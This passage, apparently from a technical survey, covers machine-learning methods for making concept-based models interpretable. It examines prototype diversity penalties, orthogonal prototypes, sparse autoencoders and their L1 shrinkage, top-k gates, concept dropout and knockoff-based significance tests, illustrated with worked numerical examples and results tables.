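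## Keeping prototypes apart

Gradient penalties compare concepts by the input values they react to. Some models allow a more direct comparison because each of their concepts is a vector, called a *prototype*. The model measures how close an input is to each prototype and predicts from those measurements alone. The model shows users each prototype as a typical example, so they might learn that a heartbeat trace resembles two earlier traces with long pauses. If two prototypes coincide, users see the same example twice. Researchers can discourage this by adding a penalty for prototypes that are close together, which doesn't require derivatives with respect to the input.

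### How a prototype network classifies

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built an early network of this kind in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. Like SENN, it contains an autoencoder, whose encoder $f$ turns each input $x$ into a shorter *latent vector* $z = f(x)$. The prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are vectors in the same latent space, so the decoder can turn each one into a picture. The network computes the squared distances $\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$, and a final layer converts weighted sums of them into class probabilities. These distances are the concept activations, and a small distance means that the concept is present.

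On MNIST, the encoder compressed each image's 784 pixels into 40 numbers, and the network learned 15 prototypes. Its accuracy was 99.22%, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity.

Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, adapted the network to medical signals and added a diversity penalty. Their full loss is

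$$L = E + \lambda_R R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2 + \lambda_{pd}\,\mathrm{PDL}.$$

$E$ is the prediction loss, $R$ is the reconstruction error, and PDL is the new penalty, the "prototype diversity loss". The other two terms tie the $m$ prototypes to the $n$ training examples:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i \lVert p_j - f(x_i)\rVert^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \lVert f(x_i) - p_j\rVert^2.$$

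$R_1$ pulls each prototype towards its nearest training example, so that the prototype's picture looks realistic. The coverage term $R_2$ is small when every example has a prototype nearby.

Suppose the latent space is a line, with training examples at 0, 1, 4 and 5. Prototypes at 0 and 5 give $R_1 = 0$ and $R_2 = 0.5$. If both prototypes are at 0, $R_1$ is still 0, but $R_2$ rises to 10.5. The coverage term $R_2$ therefore discourages duplicate prototypes that leave much of the data uncovered.

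It can't always separate them, though. If we add a third prototype at 5.2, it isn't the nearest one to any example, so $R_2$ doesn't affect it. $R_1$ pulls it to 5, where it duplicates the second prototype. Moving it to 1 would halve $R_2$, but neither term does this.

Gee and colleagues note that prototypes spread out easily on MNIST because the digits form separate clusters. They found that prototypes tended to become extreme cases at the edge of the data when classes overlap. They added the diversity penalty to spread the prototypes over the regions where the classes are hardest to tell apart.

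### The inverse-log penalty

The penalty takes each prototype's squared distance to the nearest of the prototypes after it in the list, averages these distances, and inverts the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathrm{PDL} = \frac{1}{\log d + \epsilon}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\min_{i>j}\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ is there for numerical stability. Gee and colleagues wanted a penalty that is large for close prototypes and small for distant ones, and they used the logarithm to stop it from vanishing too quickly as the distance grows. The formula does this only when $d$ is above 1. Ignoring $\epsilon$, its values are:

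| Average squared distance $d$ | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | −1.44 |
| 0.99 | −99.5 |
| 1.01 | 100.5 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

The curve is low and almost flat at large distances. It rises as the prototypes approach each other and tends to infinity as $d$ falls to 1. Just below 1 the logarithm is negative, so the curve starts again from minus infinity, then rises towards zero as $d$ approaches 0.

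The slope is $-1/(d \log^2 d)$, which is negative on both sides of $d = 1$, so a small enough training step always increases $d$. Above 1, this spreads the prototypes out as intended. Below 1, it pushes $d$ up towards 1, where the loss falls without limit, while just above 1 the loss is arbitrarily high. With very small steps, training would keep $d$ just below 1, and this term would dominate all the others. With larger steps, the steep slope could push $d$ past 1, after which the prototypes would spread out normally.

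The penalty's value is also misleading when $d$ is below 1. Prototypes that have completely collapsed have a penalty of about zero, which is lower than the penalty for any set with $d$ above 1. Adding $\epsilon$ only moves the break, for example to $d = 0.99$ when $\epsilon = 0.01$. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1 + d)$ would remove the break.

The experiments probably avoided the break. The latent vectors had more than 500 entries, and Li and colleagues initialized their prototypes with random values between 0 and 1. With 500 entries, two random prototypes have an expected squared distance of about 83. The curve is so flat there that doubling $d$ reduces the penalty by only 0.03. This may be why Gee and colleagues used weights of 500 to 2,000 for this term, compared with 0.05 for the others.

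Averaging the distances creates another weakness, because one outlier can satisfy the penalty while the other prototypes stay together. Suppose nine of ten prototypes are identical and the tenth is at a squared distance of 1,000 from them. Then $d$ is 100, the same as if all neighbouring prototypes were at a squared distance of about 111 from each other.

### Heartbeats and breathing

Gee and colleagues tested the penalty on recordings from premature babies, whose heart rate or breathing can suddenly slow or stop. They turned each recording into a picture of the waveform a clinician would see. The heartbeat data had 2,111 segments of 15 seconds, and the breathing data had 5,347 segments of a minute. Each task had three classes of severity, and the models had ten prototypes.

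They measured diversity with two scores based on the formula

$$\Psi = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sqrt{|\phi_i|}.$$

For *neighbour diversity*, $|\phi_i|$ is the number of prototypes whose nearest training example is $i$, and $Z$ is the number of prototypes. If ten prototypes have ten different nearest examples, the score is 1. If only two share an example, the score is $(8 + \sqrt{2})/10$, or 0.94. If all ten share one, it is 0.32.

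For *class diversity*, $|\phi_i|$ is the number of prototypes from class $i$, and $Z$ is the number of classes. The published scores match a simpler measure, the share of classes with at least one prototype. They can't come from the formula, because ten prototypes in three classes would always score above 1.

| Penalty weight | Heartbeat: accuracy | Neighbour diversity | Class diversity | Breathing: accuracy | Neighbour diversity | Class diversity |
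|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1 ± 0.1% | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.78 ± 0.19 | 81.4 ± 3.6% | 0.96 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 500 | 92.7 ± 1.0% | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 82.3 ± 3.8% | 0.94 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 92.4 ± 1.3% | 0.87 ± 0.11 | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 77.1 ± 0.6% | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 93.1 ± 0.4% | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 80.2 ± 2.5% | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.23 |

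On heartbeats, the strongest penalty in the table gave the best result in every column. Accuracy rose from 92.1% to 93.1% and class diversity from 0.78 to 1.00. However, the gain in class diversity could come from just two runs, because 0.78 ± 0.19 is what three runs would give if one had prototypes for all three classes and the other two each missed a class. The gain of one percentage point in accuracy would be at most 21 segments, even if the test set had included all the data. The scores also come from the stage of training with the highest test accuracy, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

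The penalty brought no consistent gain on the breathing data. Class diversity was already perfect without the penalty, and the strongest penalty reduced it to 0.84. A penalty weight of 500 gave the best accuracy, but its lead of 0.9 points was much smaller than the standard deviation. Neighbour diversity at that weight was slightly lower than without the penalty. A weight of 1,000 gave perfect diversity scores but the worst accuracy, 4.3 points below the model without the penalty.

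Gee and colleagues also tried the penalty on recordings of spoken digits. A penalty weight of 500 raised diversity on every task, with similar or slightly better accuracy.

On the heartbeat data, penalty weights above 10,000 made the prototypes cluster again. The researchers don't explain why. Averaging may be part of the reason, since a few distant prototypes can lower the penalty for the whole set. A very strong penalty could also push prototypes beyond the data, where several might share the same nearest example.

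Some of the learned differences look medically useful. In a model with a weight of 10,000, two prototypes represented different forms of a severely slowed heartbeat, one with gradually growing gaps between beats and the other with a sudden long gap. The training labels didn't distinguish between them.

### Prototypes for several signals

*Multi-Modal Prototype Learning for Interpretable Multivariable Time Series Classification* (Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl, 2021) extended the approach to several signals recorded together. Each signal has its own encoder and prototypes, much like ProbChecklist's focused extractors. A second layer of prototypes represents combinations of patterns, such as one pattern in one signal together with another pattern in a different signal.

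They apply separate diversity, similarity and coverage terms to each layer. These terms are Gee and colleagues' penalty, $R_1$ and $R_2$, but with ordinary distances instead of squared ones. The diversity term also leaves out $\epsilon$, so it is undefined when the average distance is exactly 1.

Before learning the prototypes, Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl train the encoders to pull examples of the same class together and push different classes apart until they are a set distance from each other. If that distance were 1, many prototypes would start close to the break, so the break could matter more here.

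The researchers first tested the model on artificial data, where the right answer is known. Each example had three signals that each contained one of four patterns, and a fourth signal that was irrelevant. Each of the 64 combinations of patterns was a class. The model classified every test example correctly, and its four prototypes for each relevant signal matched the four patterns. This is stronger evidence than a diversity score because it shows the prototypes are both distinct and correct. But the encoders had sorted the examples into four clusters before the model learned any prototypes, and the researchers didn't test the model without the diversity term.

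Accuracy was 94%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, on real wrist movements from people walking, running, sawing and imitating seizures. The imitated seizures had two typical patterns in one signal, and one of these also appeared in sawing.

### Orthogonal prototypes

Unlike a distance penalty, a penalty on the angle between prototypes has a natural point at which they are far enough apart, because perpendicular, or *orthogonal*, vectors have a cosine of 0. BotCL's mutual distinctiveness term compares concepts by cosine, and prototype models can apply the same idea directly to the prototypes.

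Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework*, use orthogonality twice in PDFTime, a classifier for signals. They start with random prototypes that they make orthogonal within each class, then add the penalty

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big\lVert P^c (P^c)^\top - I \big\rVert^2,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and the rows of $P^c$ are the prototypes of class $c$. The product contains the similarity of every pair, and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For two prototypes of length 1 with a cosine of 0.96, the squared differences add up to 1.84. They add up to 0 if the prototypes are perpendicular and to 2 if they are opposites, so this penalty doesn't reward opposed pairs.

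The penalty may not affect PDFTime. PDFTime updates its prototypes by moving them slowly towards weighted averages of their class's latent vectors, not by using gradients. If training treats the prototypes as constants, a penalty that depends only on them has no gradient and therefore has no effect.

The update rule can even draw prototypes together. Suppose a class has two perpendicular latent vectors, with a prototype on each. The printed formula moves each prototype towards an average that gives 73% of the weight to its own vector and 27% to the other. These two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.65.

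PDFTime averaged 78.3% accuracy on ten signal datasets. Accuracy was 76.7% when the prototypes stayed in their initial orthogonal positions, 76.1% when gradients updated them, and 75.4% with an ordinary final layer. Song and colleagues didn't test the model without the diversity penalty or with non-orthogonal starting positions. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) compared starting positions, and orthogonal ones performed better on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. That experiment didn't assess interpretability.

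Other evidence supports updating prototypes separately from the encoder. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to training the prototypes and encoder with the same loss, which can reward shortcuts that make prototypes similar. In DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, the paper measured 98% collapse in one group of prototypes and 15.9% in another. To prevent collapse, the paper gives the prototypes their own training objective.

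### Prototypes for parts of an image

Part-prototype models compare prototypes with regions of an image, so a prototype can represent a beak or a wing instead of a whole bird. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes the losses of ProtoPNet, a well-known example. A cluster loss pulls image regions towards prototypes of the correct class, and a separation loss pushes them away from prototypes of other classes. Neither loss compares prototypes of the same class with each other, so two of these prototypes could represent the beak.

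ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes. Each class has several slots, and training assigns a prototype to each slot. An orthogonality loss on the slots keeps a class from using the same prototype twice. But the loss compares only the assignments, so if two slots are assigned prototypes 1 and 2, it is zero even if those prototypes are identical.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that penalties like these are too weak. Late in training, a classifier tends to pull all the features of a class towards their average, an effect called *neural collapse*. Every prototype of the class then predicts best when it is near that average, and the prediction loss can outweigh a diversity penalty. Their model, AMP, makes orthogonality a hard constraint. After each training step, it adjusts the prototypes so that those of each class are orthogonal to each other and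 have length 1.

Orthogonality alone doesn't determine what the prototypes mean. Suppose one prototype detects beaks and another detects wings, and the features at some location have a value of 3 along the first and 4 along the second. AMP's basic score adds the squares, giving 25. If we rotate both prototypes by 45 degrees, each becomes a mixture of beak and wing, but they remain orthogonal and the score is still 25. AMP therefore adds two penalties, one for spreading a prototype's heat map over a large area and one for overlap between heat maps.

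The table shows the effect of removing each component. *Consistency* measures how reliably a prototype corresponds to the same part of the object in different images.

| Version | Birds: accuracy | Birds: consistency | Cars: accuracy | Cars: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AMP | 88.4% | 76.8 | 92.0% | 50.2 |
| No orthogonality constraint | 85.2% | 65.0 | 90.2% | 41.2 |
| No penalty on spread-out heat maps | 87.0% | 73.2 | 91.1% | 46.2 |
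| No penalty on overlap | 88.1% | 74.6 | 91.6% | 49.0 |

The orthogonality constraint matters most in AMP, and it improves both accuracy and consistency. However, Jia and colleagues don't report a version that replaces it with a soft orthogonality penalty, so their results don't rule out that a well-tuned penalty would also work.

### Far apart in latent space, alike to the eye

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that separate prototypes can still show people the same thing. Each prototype in OPAL is a fixed coordinate axis rather than a learned vector, with five axes for each class, so the prototypes stay exactly perpendicular throughout training.

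The researchers checked where in the image each prototype had its highest activation. Their collapse score is 0 if the five prototypes of a class peak in five different places and 100 if they all peak in the same place. They compared the full model with a version without *spatial competition*, a step that makes the activations of all prototypes at each location add up to 1. If one prototype has an activation of 0.9 at a location, the activations of the others there can add up to only 0.1.

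| Images | Collapse without competition | Collapse with competition | Accuracy without competition | Accuracy with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 77.3 | 1.7 | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Cars | 78.7 | 1.4 | 85.5% | 90.3% |
| Cats and dogs | 93.2 | 1.0 | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Dog breeds | 93.6 | 4.9 | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Flowers | 72.1 | 0.1 | 94.0% | 96.1% |

Without competition, the five perpendicular bird prototypes peaked in only about two different places on average. Perpendicular axes make the activations separate numbers, but those numbers can still all be highest at the bird's head.

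The fixed axes raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 points compared with otherwise identical versions of the model. But accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the prototypes are as explanations. When Carretero and colleagues removed competition and replaced each prototype's highest activation with its average activation over the image, accuracy on the birds fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, while consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3.

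Even a collapse score of zero doesn't guarantee that the prototypes show visibly different parts, because the model divides each image into 49 cells, and two neighbouring cells count as different places even if both show the head.

Distance penalties have a similar problem. Li and colleagues expect two very close latent vectors to decode to similar images because the decoder is continuous, but distant vectors don't have to decode to different images. If the decoder ignores one latent coordinate, two prototypes can be far apart along it and produce identical images. Rescaling can also satisfy a distance penalty, as it can a gradient penalty. If the encoder enlarges all its outputs and the decoder shrinks them again, the distances grow but the images don't change. $R_1$ and $R_2$ would grow too, which discourages rescaling, but the diversity penalty could outweigh them if its weight were large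 enough.

Such rescaling doesn't change cosines, but in a high-dimensional latent space they are often close to zero by chance. Two random directions in 500 dimensions typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.04. Nearly perpendicular prototypes may therefore differ in meaning no more than randomly chosen ones.

Latent distance can also exaggerate differences people barely notice. Schlinge and colleagues cite work showing that image compression and tiny, deliberately chosen changes can disrupt ProtoPNet's comparisons.

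In the heartbeat data, nearby latent vectors often represented traces with similar beat shapes but different heart rates and severity labels. A penalty based on latent distance could therefore favour prototypes that differ in beat shape, even though clinicians define the classes by heart rate. The neighbour diversity score wouldn't reveal this, because ten nearly identical traces would score a perfect 1 if they were ten different training examples.

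In a more direct test, Jia and colleagues asked 50 participants to judge how distinct the highlighted regions were. AMP did better than ProtoPNet and another prototype model, TesNet, but the models differ in several ways, so the study doesn't show how much of the advantage came from orthogonality.

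## Limiting how many concepts are active or used

A model with 3,000 concepts gives a user 3,000 numbers for every photograph, even if the concepts are all distinct. Researchers therefore limit how many concepts are active for one input, how many each class uses, or both.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of concepts but describes each input with only a few of them. Its input is usually an *embedding*, the list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from an image. For an embedding $x$, it calculates

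$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i h_i f_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of concept $i$ and $f_i$ is its learned direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a concept can be completely off. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards rebuilding the embedding. The second adds up the activations, so it is a sparsity penalty on concepts per input.

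A sparse autoencoder usually has more concepts than the embedding has numbers, because a network can pack many quantities into few numbers if they rarely occur together. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 quantities, each absent 95% of the time, into eight numbers. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the ten that mattered least to its loss. A sparse autoencoder trained on those eight numbers might recover the 22 but couldn't recover the dropped ten.

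In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) applied this method to microscope slides of prostate tissue and of lymph nodes to which breast cancer may have spread. They cut each slide into patches, computed a 512-number embedding for each patch and trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 concepts. Each patch activated ten concepts on average, and only 74 were ever active in the 7.7 million training patches, so the penalty had in effect permanently switched off the other 1,974.

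A pathologist judged that 75% of the concepts found in the lymph-node data and 86% of those in the prostate data each represented a single feature. Five of the 74 concepts represented artefacts, and three of the ten most influential concepts in the prostate model had no diagnostic value. Sun and colleagues set such concepts to zero and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.6% on the lymph-node slides and stayed at 91.6% on the prostate slides. The best conventional model scored about 94% on both. Removing the artefacts would have been much harder with 2,048 active concepts to inspect.

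### How an L1 penalty weakens the concepts it keeps

The L1 penalty charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence. Suppose the concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and a concept is present with true strength $g$. Training then chooses the activation $a$ that minimises $(g-a)^2 + \lambda a$. The minimum is at $a = g - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, three concepts would change as follows:

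| True strength | With the L1 penalty | Keeping the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

For the strongest concept, the correct activation of 1.0 gives a loss of 0.4, while 0.8 gives a lower loss of 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. The penalty removes the weak concept, as intended, but it also lowers each of the others by 0.2. As a result, the strongest concept appears 2.7 times as strong as the next, instead of twice as strong.

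The amount of shrinkage depends on whether training sums or averages the squared error over the embedding. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives the shrinkage as $cd/2$ for a penalty weight $c$ and an embedding of $d$ numbers, which holds when the error is averaged. Sun and colleagues used a weight of 0.0003 with 512 numbers. That would reduce each activation by 0.00015 if the error is summed, as in their formula, but by 0.077 if it is averaged. Penalty weights from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

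The alternative is to fix the number of active concepts. A *top-k* autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no L1 penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested top-k and L1 autoencoders for shrinkage. It held the directions and the choice of active concepts fixed, then adjusted the activations to reconstruct the input as well as possible. The activations tended to rise in the L1 models but not in the top-k models.

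Top-k keeps the same number of concepts, $k$, for a plain image as for a crowded one. Suppose $k = 2$ and the concept strengths are (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) for a crowded image and (0.6, 0.1, 0.05) for a plain one. Top-k drops the 0.7 but keeps the 0.1. *BatchTopK* keeps the four largest values across both images, so the crowded image gets three concepts and the plain one gets one.

Other designs separate the decision to activate a concept from the estimate of its strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the L1 penalty only to the part of the network that makes the decision. *JumpReLU* sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Some researchers still use the plain L1 penalty. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it with 8,192 concepts.

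### Few active concepts out of many

An image can activate few concepts even when the full set of learned concepts contains many duplicates. *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (2024) distinguishes sparsity, which means few active concepts in one image, from *parsimony*, which means no redundant concepts across the dataset. If one copy of a stroke detector responds to half of the 7s and another copy responds to the rest, each image activates only one copy, but the user has to learn both.

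An ordinary sparse autoencoder can switch concepts when an object moves, even if the object stays the same. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, found this when they gave one images of a digit sliding across the frame. Their own design gives each concept a map of activations, with separate limits on how many concepts are active and where. It used mostly the same concepts as the digit moved. They also found that changing an ordinary autoencoder's sparsity level changed the structure of its concepts, so a stricter limit doesn't simply give a shorter list of the same concepts.

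Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested whether active concepts match attributes that people labelled in bird photographs. They matched each attribute to at most three concepts that together were active in roughly the same images as those labelled with the attribute. Then they used an image editor to change one attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matched concepts switched on or off accordingly.

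They compared sets of 128 to 4,096 concepts, keeping about 32 active in most of the models. As top-k autoencoders grew, their concepts matched the labels better, up to 2,048 concepts, but their response to the edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Many of the matched concepts in the large models probably detected something that tends to accompany the attribute. BatchTopK matched best at 512 concepts, and its response to the edits followed the same pattern. All models matched far fewer attributes than a simple classifier trained on the labels, so the embeddings contained information that the autoencoders didn't isolate.

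### Few concepts per class

Once a model has concept activations $h$, a linear classifier computes class scores $Wh + b$. To make each class depend on few concepts, researchers penalise the weights $W$. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, use the *elastic net*,

$$\lambda_w\Big((1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F + \alpha\lVert W\rVert_1\Big),$$

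where $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. They set $\alpha = 0.99$, so this is almost entirely an L1 penalty. It sets many weights to exactly zero, and a zero weight means that the class ignores the concept.

Very few concepts per class are often enough. Q-SENN used about five. VLG-CBM, whose concepts are short written descriptions, also used five per class in Schrodi and colleagues' comparison and scored 78.8%, against 80.9% for the original network. Schrodi and colleagues' own model became less accurate when they raised $\lambda_w$.

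Even when each class uses only a few concepts, the scores for a single image can depend on thousands. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so five concepts per class make 5,000 links, spread over VLG-CBM's roughly 4,300 concepts. Schrodi and colleagues count a concept as active for an image if its activation isn't zero and at least one class uses it. By that count, about 3,000 of VLG-CBM's concepts affected the scores for an average photograph. A user can read five concepts to learn why the model chose "tiger", but would need nearly all of the 3,000 to learn why it rejected the other 999 classes.

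### Gates and concept dropout

Schrodi and colleagues therefore limit the concepts per image as well. They split a trained image network's embeddings into combinations of concept directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that only adds parts together. A concept's activation is the cosine similarity $s$ between its direction and the image's embedding. These similarities are almost never exactly zero, so without further steps every concept affects every prediction.

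A *gate* between the concepts and the classifier removes the weak ones. The simplest version is

$$\pi(x) = \max(0,\ s(x) - o),$$

where $o$ contains a learned offset for each concept. With an offset of 0.30, similarities of 0.50, 0.34 and 0.20 become 0.20, 0.04 and 0. This gate shrinks what it keeps, just as the L1 penalty does. A JumpReLU version would pass on 0.50, 0.34 and 0, and a top-k version passes on a fixed number of concepts. All three depend on the image, so a concept can be off for one photograph and on for the next.

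The table shows results on ImageNet. *Label-free CBM* is another model with written concepts.

| Model | Active concepts per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 80.9% |
| Discovered concepts, no gate | 3,000 of 3,000 | 79.8% |
| Discovered concepts, top-k gate | 42 of 3,000 | 79.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 3,019 of about 4,300 | 78.8% |
| Label-free CBM | 4,238 of 4,521 | 78.1% |

The gate removed 98.6% of the active concepts and lowered accuracy by half a point. It was less effective elsewhere. On the birds, 32% of the concepts stayed active and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. On photographs of places, 9% stayed active and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. VLG-CBM was slightly more accurate than the gated model on both datasets.

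The gate also limits how much label information can leak through meaningless concepts. Even random directions can produce accurate predictions if there are enough of them. When Schrodi and colleagues reduced $k$, accuracy with random directions dropped quickly, but accuracy with the discovered concepts stayed high. So each discovered concept carries more useful information than a random direction, though this doesn't show that people can understand the concepts.

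In early experiments, the classifier relied too much on a single concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), a preprint of the same work, blames the sparsity penalty on the class weights. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a tiger photograph has activations of 0.5 for "striped fur" and 0.4 for "whiskers", and the class needs a score of 2:

| Weight on stripes | Weight on whiskers | Sum of weights | Sum of squares |
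|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 10.25 |

An L1 penalty favours using stripes alone, while a penalty on squares would favour using both stripes and whiskers. Using stripes alone keeps the explanation short, but it leaves out the whiskers, and the model fails if something hides the stripes.

*Concept dropout* counteracts this by randomly setting some gated activations to zero during training. At the preprint's dropout rate of 0.2, a classifier that uses only stripes loses its evidence one time in five, while one that uses both loses all its evidence only one time in 25. Schrodi and colleagues found that a moderate rate could also improve accuracy, but saw no consistent relationship across datasets.

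Dropout made hidden units more alike in TANGOS's comparisons, but it can't do this to the concepts here because they are fixed before the classifier is trained. It can only shift weight between them, though some may already be near-duplicates.

### Testing concepts against synthetic copies

A classifier can use few concepts and still use the wrong ones. If digits are printed in random colours, the classifier should ignore a concept that measures colour, because colour is unrelated to the digit. The concept is noise for this task even if it ignores noise in the sense defined earlier, by measuring the colour exactly whatever the thickness of the pen. With limited data, the classifier may give it some weight by chance. An L1 penalty removes many such concepts but doesn't control how many remain. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that false selections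 are a particular risk when the candidates are correlated or the sample is small.

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, deal with this by making each concept compete with a synthetic copy, called a *knockoff*. They learn the concepts on one part of the data and run the test on another. The copies must meet two conditions:

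- Swapping any set of concepts with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the values unchanged.
- The copies carry no information about the label beyond what the original concepts carry.

A knockoff keeps a concept's indirect relationship to the label, which shuffling the concept's values between images would remove. Suppose a digit's width is related to the label only because it is related to the digit's shape. A shuffled copy of the width would lose that relationship, so the real width would have an unfair advantage in the comparison.

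Xu and colleagues then fit one L1-penalised linear model to the originals and copies together. Concept $j$ gets the score

$$W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde{b}_j|,$$

where $b_j$ is the weight of the concept and $\tilde{b}_j$ the weight of its copy. An important concept should have a large positive score. For an irrelevant concept, positive and negative scores are equally likely, as *One-at-a-time knockoffs* (2025) explains, so the number of very negative scores gives an estimate of how many high scores are due to chance. The test selects every concept with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ for which

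$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

Suppose $q = 0.1$, 12 concepts score at least 0.5, and none scores −0.5 or less. The ratio is 1/12, or 0.083, so a threshold of 0.5 is acceptable. At a threshold of 0.3, 14 concepts score at least 0.3 and one scores −0.3 or less, so the ratio is 2/14, or 0.14, which is too high. If all lower thresholds fail too, the test selects the 12 concepts that score at least 0.5.

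The procedure keeps the *false discovery rate* at or below $q$. This rate is the share of selected concepts that are irrelevant, averaged over many repetitions. In a trial on face images, Xu and colleagues created artificial labels from a few known concepts, so they knew which ones mattered. The knockoff test kept the false discovery rate below 10%, while L1 selection exceeded 10% in most cases.

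The guarantee covers the selected set as a whole, and *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null* (2026) points out that an individual selection's probability of being false can be much higher than $q$. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a test with $q = 0.1$ selects either at least ten concepts or none, so it would be useless for a checklist with eight.

Near-duplicate concepts are harder to interpret, and they also weaken the test. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), which selected 129 of 512 concepts from a language model, makes its copies with a common recipe in which near-duplicates limit how far any copy can differ from its original. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.99 and all the others are uncorrelated, every copy has a correlation of 0.98 with its original, so few concepts could clearly beat their copies.

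### When over 80% of concepts pass

The test was much less selective on concepts learned from real images. Xu and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which rebuilds images from roughly independent concepts, on MNIST digits in six colours. Over 80% of its concepts passed the test as important for recognising the digit, including those for colour and brightness. Over 80% of concepts also passed in a concept bottleneck model that predicted gender from labelled facial features.

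This is consistent with the guarantee, because the test treats a concept as unimportant only if its weight in the best linear model is exactly zero. Learned concepts rarely meet that condition. For example, a "colour" concept that changes slightly with the shape of the digit has a tiny nonzero weight, which the test will detect with enough data.

Xu and colleagues therefore changed the concepts instead of the test. They trained the extractor and a linear classifier together and added *concept sparsity regularisation*, an L1 penalty on the classifier's weights $\beta$. Without concept labels, the loss is

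$$\alpha_1 L_{\text{rebuild}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{indep}} + \alpha_4 L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha_5 \lVert\beta\rVert_1.$$

This penalises the number of concepts used per class, like the elastic net above, but it also affects what the extractor learns. The extractor can lower the loss by moving all the information relevant to the label into a few concepts. It could also lower the loss by enlarging the activations so that smaller weights suffice, but the independence term discourages this by keeping the activations close to a standard normal distribution.

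As $\alpha_5$ increased, fewer concepts passed. In Xu and colleagues' digit example, the concepts for shape and width still passed, but those for colour and brightness no longer did. They chose these four concepts by eye, but also ran a broader check in which they varied each concept, rebuilt the image and recorded how often a separate classifier's prediction changed. Varying the selected concepts generally changed the prediction more often.

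Accuracy also rose, but the sparsity penalty may not be the reason. Xu and colleagues always set $\alpha_4$ to 100 times $\alpha_5$, so increasing the penalty also put more weight on predicting well. It is more useful to compare the accuracy of all the concepts with that of only the selected ones. The two were equally accurate on the digits, but on the faces the selected concepts became less accurate than the full set as the penalty grew. This suggests that the test had started to miss concepts that mattered for the faces.

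### Concepts that matter for a single image

An L1 penalty on class weights selects the same concepts for a class in every image. If it sets a concept's weight for "sparrow" to zero, the concept can't support that class even in a photograph where it would help. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023) object to the penalty for this reason in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*. Some concepts in their own model were active in only one to three images of a class, and they expect that an L1 penalty would eliminate these.

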